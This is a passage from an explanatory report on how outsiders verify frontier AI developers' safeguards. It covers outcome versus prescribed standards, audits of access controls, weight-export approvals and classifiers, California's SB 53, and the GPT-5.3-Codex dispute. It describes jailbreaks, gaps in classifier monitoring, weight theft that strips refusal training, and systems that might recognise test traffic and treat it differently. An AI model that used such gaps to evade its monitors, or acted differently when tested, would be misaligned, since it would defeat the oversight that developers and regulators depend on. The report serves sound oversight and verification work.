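# Verifying AI Safeguards: Prescribed Measures and Outcome-Based Standards

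## Two ways to write a safety requirement

Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI systems, use some safeguards to keep users from getting dangerous help from a model and others to protect its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's protections. Developers have published promises about their safeguards since 2023, and lawmakers have begun to turn such promises into legal duties.

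A safety requirement can name a measure that the developer must have, or a result that the developer must reach by whatever means it chooses. The choice matters a lot to an outsider, meaning anyone who checks a developer without working for it, from a reader of public documents to an auditor with internal access. The outsider will want to know whether the developer has met the requirement, and may also want to know whether meeting it makes anyone safer.

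### If-then commitments

Many of the published promises contain an if-then commitment, a pledge that stated protections will be in place if a model reaches a stated dangerous capability. METR, a non-profit that works on AI evaluations, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company policy built on it appeared that September. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that had published a safety framework by December 2025. All twelve frameworks describe protections for deployed models, but only nine set capability thresholds.

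*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) works through one such commitment in detail. Karnofsky had helped METR develop the idea. He disclosed that he is married to the president of Anthropic, one of the developers concerned, and has a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through his spouse.

The "if" in Karnofsky's example is that a model can coach a malicious person, step by step, well enough to give that person a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. He suggested that "substantial" might mean more than 10 percent. He imagined a person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise. A description like this of who might attack, with what resources and to what end, is called a threat model.

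The "then" has two parts. The developer may deploy the model only where a determined actor would "reliably fail" to elicit such advice, and may store it only where a terrorist or terrorist group would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should not deploy or even store the model until it can. The two parts depend on each other. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users can "jailbreak" a model by using certain patterns of dialogue to get round the refusals. Someone who holds the weights can undo the refusal training altogether, so even a jailbreak-proof model is safe only if its developer keeps the weights secure.

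Both parts are outcome standards, which are requirements that state the result to be achieved and leave the means to the developer. The phrase "reliably fail" does not specify what a developer must install.

### The same commitment as a list of measures

A drafter after the same protection could write the "then" part quite differently. The version below is an illustration:

- The developer trains the model to refuse requests for help with weapons of mass destruction.
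- A classifier, which is a separate model that screens a system's inputs or outputs and blocks or flags dangerous ones, runs on every conversation.
- Access controls, which limit who can use a system and what each person can do with it, keep unverified customers away from the model's advanced biology functions.
- Any export of the model weights needs two-party authorization, so that no one person can complete it alone.
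- Before release, a team from outside the company carries out red-teaming: testing in which people or programs try to make the safeguards fail.

Each item is a prescribed safeguard, a named measure that a developer must have, whatever result it produces. This matters most for red-teaming, because a developer complies with the list above by holding the exercise, even if the team quickly defeats the safeguards. By contrast, Karnofsky described a red team that certifies the safeguards only if its own members fail to get dangerous behaviour out of the model. A drafter can therefore require red-teaming in either form, and a reader has to check closely whether the developer must hold the exercise or pass it.

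The list also leaves out the attacker. "Reliably fail" has no meaning until someone specifies who the attacker is, because a safeguard that defeats a novice with $50,000 may not slow down a foreign intelligence service. A list of measures doesn't need a threat model, which makes it easier to check, but nobody reading it can tell what the measures are supposed to withstand.

### Four questions about any safeguard

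A checker can ask whether a safeguard exists, covers every route, works day to day, and is enough.

For example, an auditor can check whether two-party authorization for exporting weights exists by asking an employee to attempt an export alone. Checking its coverage is harder, because the control may protect the main storage system but not backup copies stored elsewhere, or an administrator may be able to switch it off without a second person. Whether it works day to day depends on habits that a single demonstration will not reveal, such as colleagues approving each other's requests unread or staff using an emergency override every week.

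Even if the control passes all of these checks, two employees could still collude, or an intruder could take over two accounts. Whether those possibilities matter is a question of sufficiency, meaning whether the safeguards keep the risk as low as intended.

When a requirement names the measure, the first question is easy to answer. The checker knows from the text what to look for, and two checkers will probably agree on what they find. Questions about coverage and daily operation take more access and patience, but they still concern a known measure. The fourth question stays open, because the drafter answered it, or assumed an answer, when choosing the measure. A developer can therefore pass a compliance check, which tests whether it has met the requirement as written, while the risk is still too high.

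Under an outcome standard, the fourth question is the requirement. Proof that a classifier exists does not settle whether a determined actor would fail. "Would reliably fail" is a claim about attempts that nobody has made yet, while a red team's failure is evidence about one team with particular skills and hours. The checker also has no list to start from, so the developer must first explain what it has done and why it thinks this is enough. Karnofsky himself listed how to judge whether protections are sufficient among the field's "huge open questions."

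OpenAI's published framework shows this difficulty in practice. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes its requirement that a model reaching a "High" capability threshold have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk of severe harm before OpenAI deploys it. An outsider with a complete list of OpenAI's safeguards still couldn't tell whether the company had met this requirement without some idea of how much risk may remain.

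### Duties to plan

Regulators in other industries have long used a third form, the process requirement, which is a duty to analyse risks, plan, document and review, without fixing the measures or the result. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) is the fullest early analysis of this form, and its main examples come from food, chemicals and pollution.

For most of the twentieth century, meat inspectors in the United States checked carcasses by sight and smell, which could not easily detect microbes. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture issued rules requiring each meat and poultry plant to do its own hazard analysis. The plant must identify the hazards at every stage of processing, find the "critical control points" where it can remove or reduce them, set a limit for each point, monitor it, and write down what it will do when a reading exceeds the limit. Each plant chooses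 its own limits and technology. Government inspectors can read the plan and the records and take their own samples, and a plant that ships contaminated meat is in violation even if its paperwork is in order.

Other process duties give a checker much less to examine. Coglianese and Lazer also described a Massachusetts law that requires heavy users of toxic chemicals to write a plan for reducing their use and have a state-authorised planner certify it. The law does not oblige firms to follow their plans, and the plans are confidential, so an outsider could learn little more than that a plan exists.

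California's Senate Bill 53 is closer to the meat rules. It requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they set capability thresholds. Because the developer chooses the framework's content, an outsider checks the company against its own wording, so the precision of that wording matters legally.

Anthropic's policy has moved towards the process form from the other direction. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the original 2023 policy defined capability levels, attached required protections to each, and committed the company to pause if it could not put them in place. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. The main chapters of the July version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) cover recommendations for the whole industry,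 a safety roadmap, risk reports with outside review, and governance.

### When each form suits a regulator

Coglianese and Lazer sorted the three forms by whether the regulator steps in at the planning, acting or output stage of a firm's work. They argued that which form costs society least depends mainly on how cheaply the government can measure the results it cares about, and on how much the regulated firms differ from each other and change over time.

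| Form of requirement | Name in Coglianese and Lazer | Stage | Conditions that favour it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribed safeguard | Technology-based | Acting | Firms operate in similar ways and their technology is stable |
| Outcome standard | Performance-based | Output | The regulator can measure results, or a close proxy, cheaply |
| Process requirement | Management-based | Planning | Firms differ or change quickly, and results are costly to measure |

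Frontier AI appears to fit the last row, but not perfectly. Only a handful of companies build these systems, in broadly similar ways, which would favour prescribed safeguards if the technology were not changing.

Results are even harder to verify. The regulator wants no catastrophe to happen, but a year without one is little evidence of how likely it was. The regulator might measure a proxy instead. Coglianese and Lazer pointed out that a regulator can calculate a plant's carbon dioxide emissions from its inputs, without a detector on the chimney. A red-team result is surely some evidence of the chance of a real attack, but it has no such fixed relation to it.

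Their case for process requirements assumes that firms usually know better than the government how to reduce a risk, but have no motive of their own to spend money on the public's behalf or to reveal what they know. A duty to plan therefore works only if the regulator can get firms to take public goals seriously in their plans and then carry the plans out, a condition that bears directly on verification. Otherwise, they warned, firms will probably not implement costly plans in ways that serve the public.

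### Deciding early or deciding late

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is determined. A rule's content is fixed before anyone acts, while a standard's is determined afterwards, when an adjudicator applies it to what somebody did. Rules typically cost more to create, whereas standards tend to cost more to use, both for people deciding how to act and for the adjudicator. Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to follow a rule when they can work out in advance, at little cost, what it requires of them.

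His distinction differs from the one between measures and results. "In a test set by the regulator, no more than one attack in a thousand may succeed" is an outcome standard in this report's terms, but he would call it a rule because its content is settled beforehand. "Appropriate access controls" names a type of measure but leaves someone to decide later what was appropriate. Requirements for measures and requirements for results can both be vague, and for a checker this is a separate problem from sufficiency.

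Rules and standards also divide the work differently. A rule has to be drafted once, and again at each revision, while every developer and every checker has to interpret a standard. When there are few developers and the technology changes fast, drafting a rule may not seem worth the effort to a government. It looks more worthwhile to a journalist or academic with no power to demand documents, who can apply a clear rule to public facts but can do very little with a word like "sufficiently".

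In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) applied this older debate to frontier AI. They treated specificity as a spectrum from detailed rules to broad principles, and argued that lawmakers should choose a point on it separately for each requirement. Their term "principle-based" covers both outcome-based and management-based regulation, so their proposal leaves open the choice between outcome standards and process requirements.

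They went through nine safety practices from a list the British government published in 2023. They thought duties to report information about models could already be quite specific, because it is fairly clear what a government should ask for. They placed security controls near the middle, because good security depends on details of implementation, but national security experts know enough to write fairly prescriptive guidance. Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, had just written such guidance for model weights.

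Requirements for preventing misuse should stay abstract. For some years developers had relied mostly on training models with human feedback to refuse harmful requests, but newer research suggested that changing a model's internal representations might work better. A standard that named the older technique could have locked it in. Schuett and colleagues preferred standard-setting bodies to name objectives, such as a certain level of robustness to jailbreaking.

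Overall, they advised starting with high-level principles, having regulators and third parties closely watch how developers carry them out, urgently building up regulators' expertise, and moving towards rules as good practice emerges. They listed seven assumptions behind this advice and conceded that a reader who rejects any of them might reasonably want more rules sooner.

For an outsider, the most important of the seven assumptions is that regulators are better placed to judge whether a company's practices are adequate than to write detailed rules. This is plausible, since people can judge work they couldn't do themselves. But another of the assumptions is that regulators have limited expertise and information. If regulators don't gain the expertise they need, a principles-based regime leaves the fourth question to the developer.

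Schuett and colleagues also acknowledged that the gap between company incentives and the public interest is as much a reason to expect box-ticking under narrow rules as it is to distrust companies with broad principles. Box-ticking means meeting the letter of a requirement without providing the protection it was meant to bring.

### The dispute over vague frameworks

Critics think the companies' frameworks leave too much to discretion. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) collects their complaints. For example, one threshold in OpenAI's 2023 framework depended on whether a model gave "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons, a phrase that reasonable observers could interpret differently. Some critics want numerical risk thresholds. The British government's guidance offers a useful test of wording: "multiple observers with access to the same information would agree"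 on whether a model has crossed a threshold.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, which they acknowledged may be natural in such a young field, but they concluded that vague commitments make it hard to tell whether companies have kept them.

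Better wording would solve only part of this problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes the shortage of outside assessments to three causes: most frameworks are new, little information is public, and standardised external audits are lacking. Even when a requirement is worded precisely, observers cannot agree on much without "access to the same information".

The case for flexibility rests on more than self-interest. Microsoft's framework argues that qualitative capability thresholds offer "important flexibility" while the understanding of risk is still developing. That passage is about thresholds, but the argument also applies to safeguards, because a fixed list of them reflects what seemed sensible when it was written.

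Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026, a pace few legislatures could match. Anthropic (2026) attributed the February rewrite to what it had learned about the policy's benefits and shortcomings in more than two years of use. A critic could read the same history as a warning that a developer free to revise its promises may do so before anyone holds it to them.

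How much this matters depends partly on what the commitments are for. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* is a post about Anthropic's rewrite of its policy, by someone who had worked with METR on the original idea. It recalls that one aim was to make developers hurry to get protections ready. On that view, the commitments did not have to be ironclad, because a company would be embarrassed to fall short of its own standard. However, this works only if others can tell that the company fell short.

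Critics object mainly to vague requirements, while developers object to having their methods prescribed. A requirement that specifies a precise result but leaves the method open would address both complaints, if an outsider could measure the result at reasonable cost. For safeguards against weapons advice, that depends on how well one red team's failure to get such advice predicts whether the next attacker will fail.

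## How outsiders check that a named safeguard is in place

An outsider can check a named safeguard without predicting whether the next attacker will succeed. The checker has to find the measure the requirement describes, determine how much it covers, and learn whether people use it as intended. Four kinds of evidence help, but outsiders' access to them varies widely.

| Evidence | What it can show | Who can usually get it |
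|---|---|---|
| Configuration: the settings a system is running under | That a measure exists at the moment of inspection | Employees, and auditors with internal access |
| Logs: automatic records of requests, approvals and blocks | How a measure operated over weeks or months | Employees, and auditors with internal access |
| Staff interviews | Shortcuts, exceptions and systems that nobody wrote down | Auditors and regulators, sometimes journalists |
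| Test requests: attempts to do what the measure should prevent | How a measure responds to one attempt | Anyone with an account if the measure faces users, otherwise only people inside |

### Access controls

Suppose a developer promises that only verified customers can use a model's most dangerous capabilities. An outsider can open an ordinary account, request something restricted and see whether the service refuses. A refusal shows that some barrier exists for that account on that day. To learn more, the outsider needs the criteria for approving customers, the list of approved customers and the log of refused requests.

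Outsiders have more difficulty checking whether a safeguard covers everyone who uses the model. Customers may reach the same model through a chat product, a programming interface for businesses or a cloud company's resale service, each with its own settings. A large customer may have negotiated an exemption. A business can also pass every identity check and then offer the model to thousands of people the developer has never checked.

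OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) shows how much the details of a safeguard matter. A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests and safeguards, and GPT-5.3-Codex is a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026. The card says that OpenAI restricts access to risky cybersecurity capabilities "based on a clear trust bar." The card also says that anyone who logs in has these capabilities by default, subject to monitoring, and that only frequent users must verify their identity to keep them. It adds that business customers with many end-users "can" attach a label that identifies each one, so OpenAI's ability to act against an individual depends partly on whether the customer does so. Someone who read only the sentence about a trust bar would overestimate the barrier, and might assume that all users must prove who they are.

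How well the control works day to day depends on the people and contractors who vet applicants. An auditor could read a sample of approved applications, ask reviewers how long they spend on each, or apply under a false but plausible identity. OpenAI says the remaining risks include failures by its identity-verification vendor and banned users who return under new names. Even perfect vetting would not make the control sufficient, because an employee of a legitimate security firm can misuse the firm's access.

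### Two-party authorization

The public can see almost nothing of this control because account holders cannot request an export of the model weights. Outsiders without internal access have only the developer's word. An auditor with internal access can have an employee attempt an export alone, and can also read the configuration to see which accounts count as approvers and whether one person holds two of them.

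The checker can read the approval log next, but it records only the exports that went through the control. If an engineer copied the weights by another route, the log would not show it. The checker therefore also needs a record that the control does not produce, such as network traffic data. The weights of a large model can take up hundreds of gigabytes or more, so the checker should ask about any transfer of that size that has no matching approval.

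A rule about exports from the weight repository does not cover copies kept elsewhere. A developer can truthfully say that every export needs two approvals while working copies sit on the servers that answer users' requests, in a researcher's test environment, or with a company that hosts the model. Auditors therefore also need to check that the developer's inventory lists every copy. They can search storage systems for files of the right size and ask the engineers who keep the service running where they would get a copy if the main store failed.

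Many companies keep an emergency override for when no approver is reachable, which is not a fault in itself. The checker wants to know how often staff used it, who reviewed each use afterwards, and whether the person using it could have edited the record. The checker also wants to know how long ordinary approvals take, because a second person who usually approves within a few seconds is probably not reading the requests. With management's consent, an auditor could have an employee submit a request that should be refused, such as sending weights to an unfamiliar destination, and see whether a colleague approves it.

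### A deployed classifier

Outsiders can send requests to a service that has a classifier, but they may not be able to tell whether a refusal came from the classifier or from a model trained to refuse. The developer could therefore have switched the classifier off without their noticing. To tell the two apart, testers need access to the configuration or to a special version of the system. OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, a version of GPT-5.3-Codex with its monitor switched on and blocking, so that the institute could test the safeguards.

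Even a clear test result depends on the developer's honesty. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that a dishonest developer might recognise test requests by their wording or the tester's internet address and treat them differently from ordinary traffic, though it adds that recognising tests may be difficult.

In the system OpenAI describes, the statement "a classifier runs on every conversation" is true only of the first of two models. That model is a fast topic filter that decides whether a message concerns cybersecurity. If it does, the system passes the message to a slower reasoning monitor, which judges whether the content is dangerous. OpenAI set the filter to catch at least 90 percent of cybersecurity content in a test sample that resembled real traffic, so up to a tenth of such content could pass without being examined by the monitor.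 Much of that tenth may be harmless, and the share of dangerous content that the filter misses could be higher or lower than a tenth.

A checker also has to confirm that the classifier now running is the same one that was tested. OpenAI's red teams worked with earlier versions of the model, and OpenAI changed the monitor's configuration a few times during the tests and later revised its policy on what counts as high-risk content. OpenAI thought the newer model was unlikely to change the results much. An auditor with internal access could compare version numbers and settings, but a reader of the card has to accept OpenAI's judgment.

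An outsider who confirms that a classifier is deployed may still not know what happens after it flags something. OpenAI's system can block a response, send the user's traffic to a less capable model, add to the account's record, or pass the case to investigators. In a deliberately difficult test set, only about 24 percent of the model responses that the monitor flagged belonged to the categories it was meant to catch. OpenAI acknowledges that false alarms can delay the discovery of real attackers, so an auditor checking whether the measure works day to day should look at the queue of cases awaiting human review. Auditors also need adversarial testing to find out whether a working classifier stops a determined attacker.

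### One date or a whole period

Security auditors have long distinguished between having a control and keeping it working. Companies that handle other firms' data often commission a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accounting firm examines their controls under standards from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. In a Type 1 report, the auditor gives an opinion on whether the controls were suitably designed on one date. In a Type 2 report, the auditor also gives an opinion on whether they operated effectively over a period, usually three months to a year.

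For two-party authorization, a Type 1 auditor might read the company's policy, inspect the settings on 30 June and confirm that the system has a rule requiring a second approver. A Type 2 auditor would pick a sample from the list of exports from January to June and ask for the record of both approvals for each export. If two of 25 sampled exports lacked a second approval, the report would list them as exceptions, and its readers could decide how much they mattered.

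A Type 2 report is therefore much better evidence about daily operation. It is weaker evidence about coverage, because the company describes the system the auditor will examine. A developer could obtain a clean Type 2 report on the product that stores its customers' data while its model weights were in a research cluster outside the audit's boundary. The phrase "SOC 2 compliant" on a website doesn't specify the report's type, period or boundary, and companies normally show the full report only to customers and others who agree to keep it confidential.

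Timing is a particular problem for AI developers. A report on the period to June provides no evidence about a data centre that opened in August, and a developer may release several models before the next report. The standards also apply to business systems in general, so a clean opinion does not mean the auditor has concluded that the controls would stop a foreign intelligence service.

### What public documents can support

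Journalists, academics and most legislators never see an audit report or a log. They rely on the documents that developers choose to publish, and two studies show how much outsiders can learn from them.

Stelling and colleagues divided their 65 criteria into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. They scored each of the 780 combinations of developer and criterion from 0 to 100 percent, with supporting quotations and reasons. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases like "we may consider." They read only the frameworks, not system cards or research papers, because a practice a company once described in a paper may not be a lasting commitment.

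Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, OpenAI came next with 33, and Cohere was last with 8. The median was 18 percent. A developer that copied the best provision on each criterion from any of the twelve would have scored 51 percent, so a good part of the shortfall came from not adopting what competitors had already written. The study used Anthropic's policy from May 2025, before the company rewrote it. SaferAI, which ran the study, disclosed that it had helped write the framework of G42, which came third with 24 percent.

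The scores for security measures come closest to a test of named safeguards, and they differ sharply from the overall ranking.

| Developer | Overall score | Score for describing security measures |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 18% | 74% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 49% |
| Anthropic | 34% | 40% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 40% |
| Meta | 21% | 10% |
| xAI | 16% | 0% |
| Naver | 10% | 0% |

Amazon's framework has nearly three pages on security infrastructure and names specific encryption standards. xAI's framework states only that the company has "implemented appropriate information security standards." An auditor with access could look for the named encryption at Amazon but would not know what to look for at xAI.

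However, these scores measure what companies wrote. As Stelling and colleagues acknowledge, a developer with strong practices and sparse documents will score too low, and one with detailed promises and poor follow-through will score too high. They cite xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. They also scored whether a framework describes a process but could not judge whether the process is any good.

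Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tried to score companies on their conduct. Between July 2023 and July 2024, sixteen companies made eight commitments to the White House on matters such as red-teaming, weight security and public reporting. The researchers turned these into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company earned a point only if material it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. The average score was 53 percent, with OpenAI highest at 83 percent and Apple lowest at 13 percent.

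Two researchers scored every item independently and agreed on about 76 percent of them before discussing the rest, which is a low rate for yes-or-no questions. They attributed the disagreement mainly to ambiguous commitments and to differences in how much detail companies published, so breaking a vague promise into separate items evidently doesn't make it precise.

Model weight security had the lowest average score of the eight commitments, at 17 percent. The three indicators were cybersecurity practices for weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights. Eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest, with two points out of three. The paper's results section gives the average as 22.9 percent, but this cannot be right, because the other five companies scored at most two points each, which makes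 the highest possible average 20.8 percent. The 17 percent in the abstract is consistent with the other figures.

A high score can be just as hard to interpret. Companies averaged 92 percent on the commitment to watermark audio and images or otherwise record their origin, largely because half of them did not make models that produce either and so passed without having to do anything.

### Not disclosed and not done

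A zero from Wang and colleagues means that they found no adequate published evidence, not that the company lacks the measure. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish proof, and some had a good reason not to, since details of how a company guards its weights could help a thief. Others may have shown evidence to a government in confidence. Weight security also mattered less for several signatories because they largely did not develop models.

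OpenAI earned no point for an insider-threat programme on the evidence available at the end of 2024. Its February 2026 system card mentions "Insider-Risk programs" in a list of security teams. Readers cannot tell whether OpenAI started these programmes in between or had them all along and did not mention them. The phrase might now earn OpenAI the point, even though readers cannot learn from it what the programmes do.

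A company's failure to disclose a safeguard is stronger evidence that the safeguard is missing if the company would have had a reason to disclose it. Wang and colleagues also found low scores for schemes that reward outsiders for reporting flaws, with eight companies scoring zero. A company has every reason to advertise such a scheme, because outsiders cannot respond to an offer they have not heard of. "Not disclosed" is therefore fairly strong evidence of "not done" for these schemes, but weak evidence for controls on model weights.

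Companies could probably disclose more without helping attackers. At least one company met each of the three indicators for weight security, and Wang and colleagues infer that others could too. They recommend that future commitments state what evidence would show completion. That would help, but outsiders who rely on a published statement that a measure exists are still taking the developer's word for it.

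### When the developer's wording becomes the test

Since January 2026, California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) has required large developers to publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks, which gives some of these published promises legal force. The law defines such risks as incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage, and it bars companies from making misleading statements about their compliance (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). It also protects whistleblowers in AI companies and requires developers to report certain safety incidents (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). A company that breaks its own framework can face a fine of up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear.

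Under this arrangement, a precise promise creates more legal risk than a vague one, so companies have a reason to put less in the document that binds them. If a developer writes that every export of weights needs two approvals, the state's attorney general can ask for the approval records. The attorney general has much less to check if the developer promises only "appropriate controls".

The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' safety promises, thinks Anthropic responded in this way. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which presents the group's findings, reports that Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework just before the law took effect, while its voluntary policy held the more detailed commitments. Stelling and colleagues also found the voluntary policy more comprehensive and scored it for that reason. Anthropic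 may have had other reasons for keeping a legal filing separate from a policy it revises often. Either way, the attorney general enforces the filed document.

Critics also doubt that anyone would notice a violation. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement would have to begin with press reports, whistleblower tips or the attorney general's suspicions. A control like two-party authorization leaves no public trace, so enforcing it would probably depend on an employee coming forward.

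### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first prominent allegation under SB 53 came within weeks of the law taking effect and did not require an inside source. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that threshold but could not rule it out. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without safeguards that its own framework required at that level. OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it complied with the law and that the group had misread the framework.

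OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the requirements in a table. For a model with High cybersecurity capability, the safeguards column includes protections against misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) "for large-scale internal deployment," with no other condition. Long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction, appears in the neighbouring column on risks. There, OpenAI warns that a model with both capabilities could get round its technical controls and compromise its ability to track other risks.

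OpenAI argued that it had meant the safeguards to apply only when High cybersecurity capability and long-range autonomy occur together. The table's layout partly supports this reading, since the safeguards column is headed "risk-specific" and the misalignment risk beside it involves autonomy. The wording favours the Midas Project's reading, because OpenAI could have written the condition into the requirement and did not. A second table in the framework calls for a misalignment report on any model with High capability in a tracked category, but that entry is in a row about long-range autonomy, so either side could cite it.

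In the system card, OpenAI called the wording "ambiguous" and promised to make it more explicit. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said it did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before releasing the model.

The two sides disagreed much less about which safeguards were in place than about whether the framework required anything more. OpenAI said it monitored its staff's use of the model, but only after the fact, and conceded that this would not be adequate for a formal report on the safeguards for internal deployment.

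Even when a requirement names an exact safeguard, outsiders can't check compliance unless they can tell when the requirement applies. The two readings also differ in how easy that is. On the Midas Project's reading, the requirement was triggered by OpenAI's public announcement that it was treating the model as High. On OpenAI's reading, an outsider must also know whether the model has long-range autonomy. OpenAI said that it did not, based on indirect tests and internal expert judgment, but admitted that it had no robust way to measure this ability. The Midas Project doubted the conclusion because a less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

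Numerical limits do not always prevent such disputes. Gallagher describes a rule in xAI's framework against deploying a model that lies more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week after publishing the framework, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9 percent. The company said the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding, but its critics disagreed.

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation into the Codex case. Without a ruling, outsiders have no authoritative way to choose between the two interpretations of the text.

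### How detailed a framework should be

California's officials now have to decide how much to demand of these documents. In November 2026, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, named the level of detail in frameworks as an early design choice that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. Scott Singer was the report's lead writer. One of its writers has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. The choice matters beyond California because the state's law has inspired similar ones elsewhere. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, compares California's law with those of New York and Illinois.

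The Carnegie report gives familiar reasons for leaving the content to developers: they hold much of the expertise, and early rules may entrench ineffective policies, although waiting may leave the public exposed. SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own practices, relies on them to disclose evidence about those practices, and gives government bodies powers to verify their claims. This description is more hopeful than the one from Americans for Responsible Innovation. Both can be right about the current law, since officials can have the power to verify claims without routinely using it. But the more California relies on developers' own designs, the more detail its officials need in order to check anything.

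A framework that listed every security setting would help attackers and would be out of date within months. In the Codex dispute, neither side complained that the framework failed to specify a technique. One more sentence on whether the safeguards depended on long-range autonomy would have settled the argument about wording without revealing anything sensitive. Frameworks could state exactly what triggers a safeguard, which models and copies it covers, who can grant exceptions and what record will prove it operated, without prescribing the engineering.

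California may soon stop leaving the wording to companies. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), published by the governor's office on 18 November, contains recommendations that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing and verification throughout a model's development and use. The governor had recently signed two bills that begin to set up independent verification. SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. The baseline standards are still a proposal.

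### Checking without trusting the developer

Audits usually start from systems and records that the developer controls. In a RAND working paper, Baker and colleagues asked what a verifier could establish about a party determined to cheat. They had rival states in mind, but the methods could apply to companies too. They focused on rules about the models, data and code behind large-scale AI work, meaning work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for months.

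A developer would first declare what its chips had been doing. The verifier would then check that the declared models and outputs came from the declared computations, and that the models had the required properties. It would also check that known data centres had done no undeclared work and that there were no hidden ones. Security features built into the chips could log traces of their activity, or devices attached to the cables between chips could record the data passing through. The verifier could also repeat a sample of the declared work on trusted machines and use power meters to check the declared total.

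A rule that a classifier must screen a model's traffic fits this scheme fairly well. Screening is a computation on the model's inputs and outputs, so a verifier could in principle rerun a sample of conversations and check whether the classifier had screened them. The same approach might confirm that a model went through a required evaluation before mass deployment, or that the deployed model is the one testers examined.

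Two-party authorization fits much less well, because whether a second person approved an export depends on accounts, permissions and people, and copying a file takes hardly any computing power. The same goes for most of a company's cybersecurity, which depends on laptops, passwords, office doors, suppliers and staff habits. A verifier could account for every calculation on every AI chip and still know nothing about these. Baker and colleagues leave companies' general cybersecurity mostly outside their scope, with partial exceptions for rules about security within a chip or a cluster of chips.

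Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could evade chip-based and device-based checks until research and infrastructure advance substantially. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews need little new technology, and they cover some of the cybersecurity practices that hardware checks miss. Whistleblowers would be well placed to reveal whether most employees follow a security practice that affects their daily work, but far fewer people could report on a control that only a handful of engineers use.

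## How outsiders check a claim that misuse is prevented

To test an outcome standard such as Karnofsky's, that a determined actor would "reliably fail" to get weapons advice, someone has to decide who the actor is, what counts as failing, who will play the attacker, and how much time and help that person gets. Someone then has to judge what the results imply about people outside the test. The developer usually makes most of these choices, and each can change whether the safeguards pass.

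### Five steps from wording to verdict

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from early 2025, recommends that developers work through five steps:

1. State the requirement. If the usage policy forbids users to carry out cyberattacks with the model, the requirement is that safeguards must prevent them from doing so. The developer should add which attackers it has in mind and what it is assuming.
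2. Describe the safeguards. Some stop users from getting harmful output, some keep attackers from reaching the system at all, and some keep the other safeguards effective over time.
3. Gather evidence that the safeguards are sufficient. This can come from red-teaming, from stored collections of known attacks, or from attacks that AI systems generate. Third parties should either collect some of the evidence or assess what the developer has collected.
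4. Plan regular reassessment, because people will keep inventing new jailbreaks after release.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan justify the claim, write down the reasoning, and show it to outsiders for criticism. The institute also sees value in publishing a version, with sensitive parts removed if necessary.

The first step rewords a rule for users as a claim about safeguards, which a tester can try to refute. But the procedure supplies no numbers, and a developer that follows all five steps still chooses the questions, the testers and the pass mark. In the last step, the developer also judges its own evidence, unless a regulator makes that decision instead.

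### The choices behind a test result

Anthropic has published detailed accounts of how it tested its Constitutional Classifiers, which screen a model's inputs and outputs. The company trains them on examples that language models generate from a "constitution," a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a bounty programme that paid outsiders to try to break an early version. Participants had to get a guarded model to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

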